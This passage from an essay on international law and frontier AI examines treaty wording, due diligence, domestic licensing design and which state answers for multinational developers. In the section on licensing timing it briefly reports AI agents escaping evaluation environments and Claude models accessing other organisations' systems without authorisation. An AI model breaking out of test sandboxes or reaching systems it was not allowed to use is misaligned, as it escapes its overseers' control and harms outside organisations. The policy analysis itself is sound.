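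*Pulp Mills* shows why negotiators might want both kinds of duty. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult Argentina before it authorised the mills. It did not find a lack of diligence over pollution, because Argentina had not proved one. A complainant can fairly easily establish whether a government sent a notice. To show that the government did not try hard enough, it needs evidence about how a plant operates, and in an AI case the company would hold most of the equivalent evidence.

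### From the seabed to private emitters

The seabed opinion is not binding, and it interprets a treaty with an unusual clause that protects a sponsoring state from liability for damage if the state has adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures. The Chamber relied partly on that clause to work out what effort the state owes. An AI treaty without such a clause would support the same reading slightly less.

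But international courts have since applied this reading outside mining. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice cited the Chamber when it held that the Paris Agreement's duty to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" is an obligation of conduct. The Court said the required effort extends to private actors' activities. It also quoted the Law of the Sea Tribunal's 2024 view that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private parties carry out most of the activity, as they do in frontier AI. A negotiator who wants a guarantee therefore cannot rely on the word "ensure" and should write that the state is in breach "whatever measures it has taken".

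The climate opinion also describes how a diligent state regulates companies. The state needs legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and it must monitor private operators as well as public ones. It must also actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is.

For AI, the duty to seek information may be the most useful part of due diligence. A government benefits under the attribution rules if it doesn't ask about a training run, but under a duty of due diligence its failure to ask is evidence against it, at least if it had the means to find out. The Court expects more of states with greater resources, and the two leading AI powers could not easily argue that they lacked the staff or money.

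The Court classed the duty to adopt climate policies under the UN's 1992 climate convention as an obligation of result, but held that a state does not meet it by adopting a policy "as a mere formality". The policy must be able to achieve the required goal. If an AI treaty obliged its parties to pass a law on frontier training, a law that no agency had the power to enforce would probably not meet that obligation.

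The International Court of Justice left most of the details open in its climate opinion. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt contrasts that opinion with one the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued three weeks earlier. The Inter-American judges listed specific measures, such as making companies disclose their emissions and examine climate effects along their whole value chain. They also required states to supervise companies whose activities create greater risks more strictly, and singled out fossil fuel producers and industrial farming. An AI treaty could likewise require closer supervision of frontier developers than of companies that only use their models.

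### How AI texts word the duty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, requires governments to do little about private companies. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking other appropriate measures.

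A government can "address" a risk with much less than its utmost effort. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the convention's origins in the Council of Europe, which is best known for a human rights court that hears cases against states.

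Most of the convention's other duties are direct obligations to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to LexBlog (2024), a party can meet them with existing laws. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention largely excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, so it would hardly affect an unapproved training run.

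The convention's legal effect has been limited so far. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and in late June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the European Union's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. The United States and Britain signed in 2024 but had not ratified. The EU's proposal for ratification, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), was to implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law.

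A much stricter text is If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website to a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It uses all three kinds of wording:

- Each party must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence in its jurisdiction.
- It must "not permit any entity" there to carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the run that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.
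- It must "ensure" that every cluster of AI chips above a small size is in a facility declared to a new international agency.
- It must give the agency a register of those clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

The register is the easiest of these duties to judge because it either arrives on time or does not, although checking its accuracy takes more work. "Prohibit" requires a law, but the meaning of "prevent" is less certain. The annotations say that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", which suggests that a state must guarantee the result. But the International Court of Justice has read even the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make an effort but not to succeed. The draft also requires a party that discovers a forbidden training run to report and halt it, which assumes that such runs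 can happen in a country that is trying to comply. A compliance committee would probably read "prevent" as an obligation of conduct too, although the drafters seem to want more.

"Not permit" is also ambiguous because it might cover only runs that a government knowingly allowed, or also runs that it should have discovered. The draft asks parties to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales but uses "ensure" elsewhere, so a state accusing its neighbour could argue that "ensure" must mean something stricter.

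The chip clause applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. No large country could be certain that it had found every such cluster, so it would be unwise to read the clause as a guarantee.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a narrower duty. Public AI safety institutes would examine models above a computing threshold. If they found an unacceptable risk, states "should ensure" that the developer pauses work on the model. States would also bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, which might mean only that enforcement is their job, or that a state is held responsible whenever enforcement fails.

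This ambiguity would matter less for the pause itself. Once an institute has identified one model and one company, a government with the necessary legal powers can order the work to stop. If the work continued, the government would struggle to explain why its best efforts had failed.

Negotiators could therefore use obligations of result for steps that a government controls and an obligation to ensure for what companies might do without its knowledge. A clause on training runs might say:

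> Each party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction begins a covered training run without approval. To that end, each party shall at least prohibit unapproved runs by law, inspect the facilities capable of covered runs, and order any unapproved run to stop within 24 hours of discovering it. A party that does not take these steps is in breach whether or not an unapproved run takes place.

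The words "at least" prevent a government from treating the list as complete when the technology has moved on. The last sentence settles the disputed case of a government that has no law but whose developers have not yet broken the rules. Negotiators could combine this clause with a provision that treats any unapproved run as a shortfall only for the purposes of the compliance procedure. Such a run would be enough to bring the case before the committee, but whether the government had also breached its duty to ensure would depend on its efforts.

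### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

Some lawyers argue that states must regulate dangerous AI even without a new treaty. This argument matters most for countries that refuse to join one. Customary international law, the general practice that states accept as law, normally binds every state. Foster notes that the United States remains bound by customary climate law even after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. If a similar rule existed for AI, the United States could not avoid it by staying out of a treaty, although a treaty's compliance committee would have no power over a state that had not joined.

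One version of the argument starts from old cases about harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged property in the United States. In 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. The principle therefore extends beyond pollution. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, states must try to prevent harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states.

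Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden take a different approach in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but note that most experts do not put the risk at zero. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not postpone action against a possible irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They base the duty to act on the human right to life, which obliges a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, and conclude that this duty includes regulating AI development.

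Recent climate law gives this argument some support. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* explains that the International Court of Justice found that states must protect the climate to secure human rights. The Commission's articles on prevention also define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is close to how many researchers describe the danger from AI.

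Governments would also struggle to claim that they had no warning. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat warnings from technology company leaders as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such warnings could also be evidence of what a government knew, which matters for any duty of due diligence.

Critics can object that the risk is much less certain than climate change. The Court could set a stringent standard for the climate because it had decades of assessments by a scientific panel that governments had created. For extinction by AI, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies largely on expert opinion, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The precautionary principle reduces the need for proof, but it does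 not determine which precaution a government should take. Its standard statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, also refers to cost-effective measures against environmental degradation, and lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content.

The lack of an agreed standard makes this worse. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international agreements would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also report that nobody yet knows how to design fully reliable and comprehensive tests of a model's dangers. A state accused of doing too little could reasonably ask what it should have done. The International Court allows non-binding standards to help determine what due diligence requires, so testing rules could gradually fill the gap once they are agreed.

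State practice is thin as well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* itself reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, and that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. Some governments have since regulated frontier models, but this does not show that they consider themselves legally bound to do so, because they may simply think the laws are sensible.

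The human rights argument depends less on state practice, because it rests partly on treaties that states have already accepted. But China has not ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. This second limit weakens the argument when a company's AI agents break into a foreign computer system, but not when the danger is extinction, which would kill a government's own citizens too. The articles on prevention, meanwhile, cover only harm through physical consequences. They would probably cover an epidemic that began with a model's instructions, but might not cover the theft of foreign health statistics.

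There is a fairly strong case that states already have a limited duty over private AI developers. A government that knew a developer's agents were attacking systems abroad and did nothing would probably violate the rule against knowingly allowing such use of its territory. The case for a general duty to license training runs or halt them at a particular size is much weaker. A treaty would have to create that duty, and it should state that it leaves existing obligations intact. Otherwise, states that did not join could argue that the treaty was needed because no duty existed before.

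## What a domestic licensing system must contain

A treaty clause that obliges governments to prohibit, inspect and stop unapproved training runs does not give officials any power over a company, so national law has to do that. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Texas's courts did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to obey it, because Congress had not made the judgment part of domestic law. The Court also held that the president could not change this by ordering the state courts to comply. Some countries, such as the Netherlands, give treaties direct effect, but even there a company could object to a fine that rested only on a rule addressed to governments.

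If a company began an unapproved training run, a government without a suitable statute could do little more than ask it to stop. The most direct remedy is a licensing law that requires developers to obtain permission, subject to conditions, before training or releasing a covered model.

### The minimum in the seabed opinion

In its 2011 seabed opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also interpreted the law of the sea as requiring a sponsoring state both to adopt domestic laws and regulations and to take administrative measures. Laws are necessary because a state cannot enforce all of a mining company's obligations through officials' decisions or a contract alone. Administrative measures put the laws into practice, for example through active supervision of the company.

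These measures must be in force for as long as the company has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and they must cover duties that continue after exploration ends. A company may sign its contract before its sponsoring state has legislated, but the state is not exercising due diligence and cannot claim the treaty's protection from liability until it does. An AI law would likewise have to be in force when a training run begins, and still apply while the company stores the finished model, because it could still be stolen. The Chamber also told states to keep their measures under review, since they may not stay appropriate.

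A state's measures must be "reasonably appropriate" for making companies comply. Each state chooses what suits its own legal system, so the United States and China would not need identical AI laws. But a state must act in good faith, and its choices must be reasonable and not arbitrary. Under the seabed rules, national environmental rules for mining also may not be weaker than the Authority's own. An AI treaty could set a similar minimum only once its parties had agreed on testing rules.

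The Chamber held that a contract between the state and the company cannot replace the laws that the treaty calls for, and that it creates no obligation that anyone except the company could invoke against the state. Sponsoring states also do not have to publish their agreements with companies, or even to have any, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a state had done its duty. A compliance committee would have the same problem if a government answered questions about a training run by citing a confidential agreement with the developer.

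Part of this reasoning depends on the phrase "laws and regulations" in the seabed treaty. If an AI treaty left that phrase out, a government could argue that a voluntary agreement with its developers was an adequate measure. The Chamber said that due diligence inherently requires a state to make a company's obligations enforceable, which would count against that argument, but negotiators would be safer copying the phrase.

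### Two treaties that prescribe national measures

Governments added Article 4B to the Montreal Protocol in 1997, when smugglers were selling banned chlorofluorocarbons in rich countries. It requires each party to establish and implement a system for licensing imports and exports of controlled chemicals, and to report on the system to the secretariat within three months of introducing it. The secretariat sends the Implementation Committee a list of the parties that have reported, and the Meeting of the Parties has named parties that have not reported.

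The committee can check compliance with this duty without evidence about any particular company. However, Article 4B does not specify how officials should decide on a licence or how they should punish smugglers. A party could meet the reporting duty even if its customs officers rarely checked a shipment. The article also does not require a licence to produce the chemicals. If an AI treaty copied it too closely, governments might license the export of models without licensing their training.

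The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prescribes more. Under Article VII, each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. It must back the ban with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. An annex sets the quantities above which governments must declare a chemical plant, from one kilogram of the incapacitating agent BZ to 30 tonnes of industrial chemicals such as phosgene.

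Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were slow to comply. The United States joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American companies' declarations reached the OPCW only in 2000. More than twenty years after the convention took effect, only about six in ten parties had reported laws that covered all the basic measures. Many of the others have little chemical industry, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. An AI treaty would also depend on a few parties at first, but a three-year delay by the United States or China would leave several generations of models outside the system.

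Negotiators could combine the two approaches by taking the deadline and reporting duty from Article 4B and adding a list of minimum contents modeled on Article VII. For frontier AI, that list would have seven parts: a defined trigger, permission before training or release, access to records and models, inspection, power to stop a training run, penalties large enough to deter violations, and an adequately staffed authority.

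### What needs a licence, and when

The trigger determines which models need a licence. Drafters can base it on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or the developer's size. Computing power is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same hardware, and a company could avoid it by splitting one training run into several smaller ones unless the law counted linked runs together.

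A model's abilities are a better guide to its danger than the computing power used to train it, but nobody knows them for certain until training is well under way, so they can't be the only trigger for a licence to train. A revenue threshold spares start-ups, but a well-funded new company could train a large model before it had earned anything. The best compromise is probably to use computing power to decide who must apply, and to let the authority require a licence for a smaller model if tests show that it is dangerous.

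Drafters must also decide when a company needs a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could license any or all of them. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it.

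Licensing only a model's release is simpler, because officials have a finished model to test. But a licence at that stage would come too late to prevent theft during training, which worries Smith, or accidents during testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

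A licence to train has the opposite weakness, because the model does not exist yet and officials can judge only the company's plans, its security and the test results of its earlier models. Smith therefore recommends making licences depend on tests at regular intervals during training, before release and after it. The decision on release matters most for models with freely downloadable weights, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

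The law also has to specify what happens if the licensing authority misses its deadline. If the company then gets its licence automatically, an overworked authority will approve models it has not examined. If silence counts as refusal, officials can block a company without giving reasons.

### Checking what the company does

The authority needs access to the company's records and models to check whether the company is complying with its licence. Officials could do this themselves or rely on an outside auditor, who can supply skills that a government lacks. But if the company chooses the auditor and only its board sees the report, the government may learn nothing. The law should therefore entitle the authority to the full report, the underlying logs and the model itself.

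The licensing system should also let the government pass this information to the treaty's committee, with protection for trade secrets. It is uncertain whether American companies could cooperate with such a committee today. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the US government's unpublished AI framework prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments.

Access also achieves little without an agreed way to test a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. Similarly, a licence condition that a model must pass a safety test would fail if nobody had written the test.

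Inspections let officials compare the records with what is happening in the data centre. Drafters must decide whether inspectors have to announce their visits and which buildings they may enter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a law that covered only developers' own premises would miss the places where training happens. National law can also weaken international inspection. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect Congress to want similar protection for model weights.

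### Stopping a run and punishing a breach

Many legislators have been unwilling to include shutdown rules in AI bills. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement. Even if every developer could shut its models down, a government would still need the legal power to order a shutdown.

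Drafters have to decide whether officials can stop a training run immediately or need a court's approval first. If officials needed full proof of danger, the developer might finish training before they had it. A halt to training is easier to justify than many emergency orders because the developer can save the partly trained model and resume if officials were wrong, though it would still have to pay for idle chips. A quick appeal after the order would therefore protect the developer while still letting officials act in time.

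Fixed fines are unlikely to deter the largest developers. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of its frontier AI law, and OpenAI's commitment of roughly $50 billion to computing in 2026 works out at nearly that much every ten minutes. A fine set as a share of worldwide turnover grows with the company, but it would be little or nothing for a new developer without revenue, so the law should also set a minimum amount. The authority could also suspend a licence, which would hurt a frontier developer more than most fines, but a government that relies on the developer for its own security might hesitate to do so.

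All these powers require competent staff. Smith considers assigning licensing to the US Commerce Department, the Energy Department with its national laboratories, or a new agency. A new agency could have a clearer purpose but would start later than an existing department because it would need time to recruit. Smith argues that the authority needs money, computing resources and in-house experts, and that speed may matter most. Without these resources, the authority would have to accept companies' accounts of their models. Drafters should not give the job to a ministry whose main task is to promote the AI industry, since it would have a reason to approve doubtful applications.

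### How current regimes compare

The United States has three relevant federal measures, none of which is a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury and two security agencies to set a classified threshold at which a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Companies may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

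*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government settled on a framework after meeting the main companies in August but kept it private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

The second measure was compulsory. On 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July. Conner calls the system that has emerged from the administration's actions de facto licensing.

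Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the third measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities), on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models through internal controls, to have an internal team and an external auditor check those controls, and to have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that there is no enforcement mechanism.

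Several American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois has since approved SB 315, the only one of the three that requires outside audits. CSIS found that California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills before the bills became law.

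| Regime | Trigger | Permission needed? | Access and inspection | Power to stop | Penalties | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Classified level of cyber capability | No | Government testing if the company agrees | None | None | Treasury and security agencies |
| US export-control order, June 2026 | Two named models | For access by non-US citizens | None | Over foreign access only | Fines and prison under export law | Commerce Department |
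| White House accord | Company's signature | No | Auditor hired by the company | None | None | AI task force, without legal powers over signatories |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly training compute and developer's revenue | No | Published frameworks and incident reports; compulsory audits in Illinois | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | State agencies and attorneys general |
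| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | No, but the developer must notify the Commission | Documents and model evaluations | Can restrict or recall a model on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission's AI Office |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing, in practice before release | Officials can inspect and demand details of training data | Can suspend a service | Warnings, suspension and fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |

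Whether any of these regimes would count as due diligence depends on what a treaty required. If parties had to ensure that no developer began a very large training run without approval, all of these regimes would fall short, because none requires advance approval for training. The EU and Chinese rules come closest on other points, but the AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and China's measures exempt developers that do not offer their models to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally for months without being subject to the main duties under either set of rules.

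If a treaty required only safety tests before release and reports of serious incidents, the EU would have a good case that it complies. Its rules are binding and apply to the largest models, and regulators can fine developers or remove a model from the market. A committee would still want to know how the AI Office used its power to fine developers, which began only in August 2026. China could show that its officials check services before the public can use them. But these checks concentrate on illegal and politically unacceptable content, and a committee would ask whether officials also test models for the ability to escape a test environment or help someone make a pathogen.

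The American federal measures would do worse even under this narrower duty. The framework and the accord resemble the contracts that the Chamber found insufficient. The accord's terms are public but unenforceable, and a committee could not even read the framework. The export-control order was enforceable, but it applied to one company's models and set no general safety standard. It could also count against the United States in a later case, because it shows that the federal government can act within days when it considers a model dangerous.

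The state laws would be the better defence, because international law treats the acts of California or Illinois as acts of the United States. They best match a duty to report incidents. New York requires developers to report within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But they give no official the power to block the release of an unsafe model. President Trump also set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so his government would find it awkward to present those laws as its own best efforts.

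### The argument over licensing

Leading developers have asked for binding rules. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licensing of powerful models in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with several of the seven parts. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

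Supporters of licensing argue that ordinary liability comes too late for the worst accidents, because a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) considers the June order a workable basis for regulation but faults it for not being mandatory. Licensing also leaves records that would help in monitoring a treaty. A committee could read the application, the test results and the conditions, and check whether officials had followed them up.

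Opponents fear that licensing would protect the leading companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Smith, who favours licensing, accepts that heavy or overbroad rules could keep a few companies dominant. The danger is real, since a firm such as Anthropic already has safety staff and test results that a newcomer would have to pay for, but it depends heavily on what triggers the licence requirement. A company that can afford one of the world's largest training runs can probably afford an application, while a low threshold would burden universities and start-ups. Secret rules are worse for newcomers than published ones, because newcomers cannot prepare to meet requirements they have not seen.

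A licensing office could abuse its discretion, for example by delaying a company whose chief executive had criticised the president, so the statute should include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. These would give companies more protection than they have now, when governments can already put pressure on developers through export controls, contracts and private meetings. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The safeguards would also fit the Chamber's demand for measures that are reasonable and not arbitrary.

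American constitutional law may require such protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with downloadable weights. In 2022 the Court also held that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A president who tried to meet a treaty duty by decree would therefore run a serious risk of losing in court.

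It is harder to estimate how much licensing would slow innovation. A 60-day review matters a great deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few months, and it would also delay useful medical or scientific applications. If the review covered every leading developer at home and abroad, none would fall behind the others because of it, which is one reason to license by treaty. If China stayed outside, American companies would face a delay that their Chinese rivals did not. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the voluntary accord as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation can move faster than a licensing office, but a company that finds its own safeguards inadequate also has the strongest commercial reason to carry on.

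On balance, there is a good case for licensing the few largest training runs and a weak one for licensing AI development in general. A treaty could also accept a lighter system. Under American competition law, companies must notify the government of a large merger and then usually wait 30 days, during which officials can investigate or go to court to stop it. An AI treaty could let each party choose between the two methods:

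> Each party shall, within one year of joining, establish and implement by law a system under which no developer begins a covered training run or releases a covered model until the national authority has approved it, or has had 60 days to object and has not done so. Each party shall report on the system to the secretariat within three months of introducing it, and every year after that.

Congress might accept the waiting period more readily than a licence. But an authority with too few staff could let every deadline pass without acting, so the annual report should state how many notifications the authority received and how many it examined.

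## Which state answers for a multinational developer

A treaty can require each party to license every developer "under its jurisdiction", but several governments may have jurisdiction over the same company. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, and its American parent runs data centres on several continents.

Under general international law, a company by default has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company registered in Canada as Canadian, even though Belgians owned most of its shares. That rule determines which government may bring a claim on the company's behalf, but not who must supervise the company. A state may also regulate whatever happens on its own territory, so a single training run can fall under the laws of two or three countries, each with power over a different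 part of it.

| Link to the state | What its officials can see | What they can stop | How easily the company can change the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Accounts, board minutes and any safety records the law requires | The company's work anywhere, through orders and fines | A new subsidiary takes days, moving the parent much longer |
| Control, through a parent or main owner | Budgets, strategy and instructions to subsidiaries | Whatever the parent can forbid a subsidiary to do | Slowly, through a sale or reorganisation |
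| Data centre | Chips, electricity use and the customer's name, but seldom what the customer is training | The run itself, by making the operator cut the customer off | Quickly if the company rents |
| Research team | Staff and their documents | Work done in the country, though colleagues elsewhere may carry on | Slowly, because people have to move |
| Release | The finished model | Sales and access in that country | At once, by staying out of that market |

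The home state can best supervise a developer long term, since it can demand records from the people who make the decisions. The state with the data centre can act faster in an emergency. A rule based on release comes too late to prevent an unapproved training run, but it covers foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere that put general-purpose models on the European market, and most of those based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU.

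### Sponsorship on the seabed

The law of the sea uses both nationality and control. As the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained in its 2011 opinion, a seabed mining company needs the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, the company needs that state's sponsorship too. It must keep both sponsorships for as long as it holds its contract.

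No state has to sponsor anyone. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber reasoned that nationality and control alone do not secure a company's compliance, so the treaty also requires a deliberate decision by the state. Under an AI treaty built this way, each government would know in advance which developers it answered for. But a government could avoid answering for a developer by declining to sponsor it, and the system would then depend on everyone refusing to deal with unsponsored companies.

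The Chamber said in paragraphs 190 to 192 that if several states sponsor the same company and are liable for damage, their liability is joint and several unless the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining in the international seabed, makes a different rule. Whoever is owed compensation can claim the full amount from any one of those states, and the states then settle the shares among themselves.

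The Chamber held that developing and developed states have the same responsibilities when they sponsor a company. Otherwise, it reasoned in paragraph 159, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones in the hope of lighter regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The Chamber did leave some room for differences in capability, for example in how a state applies the precautionary approach.

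Equal standards matter even more in an AI treaty, because a developer can rent computers abroad far more easily than a mining company can find another ore field. If drafters scaled a host's duties to its resources, as in the climate opinion, the least equipped governments would owe the least supervision, and developers would have a reason to train there. A government that cannot supervise a training run can decline to host it.

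### The Metals Company

The two companies whose applications led to the 2011 opinion, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), now belong to The Metals Company, which is registered in Canada. Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, sponsors NORI, and Tonga sponsors TOML. Both companies applied for areas that the treaty reserves for the Authority or for work in association with developing states. A foreign investor could therefore gain access to those areas through a developing sponsor, even if the sponsor's rules were as strict as those of other states.

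Canada sponsors neither company, although a Canadian company owns both outright. The treaty does not define effective control, and the Authority has in practice accepted legal supervision by the state of registration without examining who owns the company. The issue is still open, and at the Authority's July 2026 session the Netherlands asked for a standard on effective control before the governing Council considers any plan to mine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In March the Council had also failed to agree on what parent companies must state about their liability.

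In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make deep-sea mining easier, including in international waters, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. On 29 April a third subsidiary, TMC USA, applied for American exploration licences and a mining permit under a 1980 US law. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention. Under their contracts with the Authority, NORI and TOML already held many of the areas that TMC USA applied for.

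The group kept those contracts. Greenpeace International's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026) quotes a filing in which The Metals Company told investors that the American applications did not cancel them, but that it "may pivot fully to the U.S. regime" if the Authority's mining rules stalled or proved unworkable. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but it drew on company filings and other public documents. It found that Gerard Barron was chief executive of both the parent and TMC USA and a director of NORI and TOML, and that NORI and TOML had revised their sponsorship agreements so that Nauru and Tonga would receive extra payments if the United States authorised one of the group's companies to mine. Nauru and Tonga, which are responsible for keeping the subsidiaries within the treaty, would therefore earn money if a sister company mined outside it.

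The Authority's Council opened an inquiry in July 2025. In January 2026 the Authority's secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors, and each replied that nothing had put it at risk of non-compliance. According to the order in ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, identified two contractors in March that needed closer attention. The Commission asked NORI whether it had contributed to anyone's appropriation of seabed minerals outside the treaty, and whether it had shared its exploration data. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and in June NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases.

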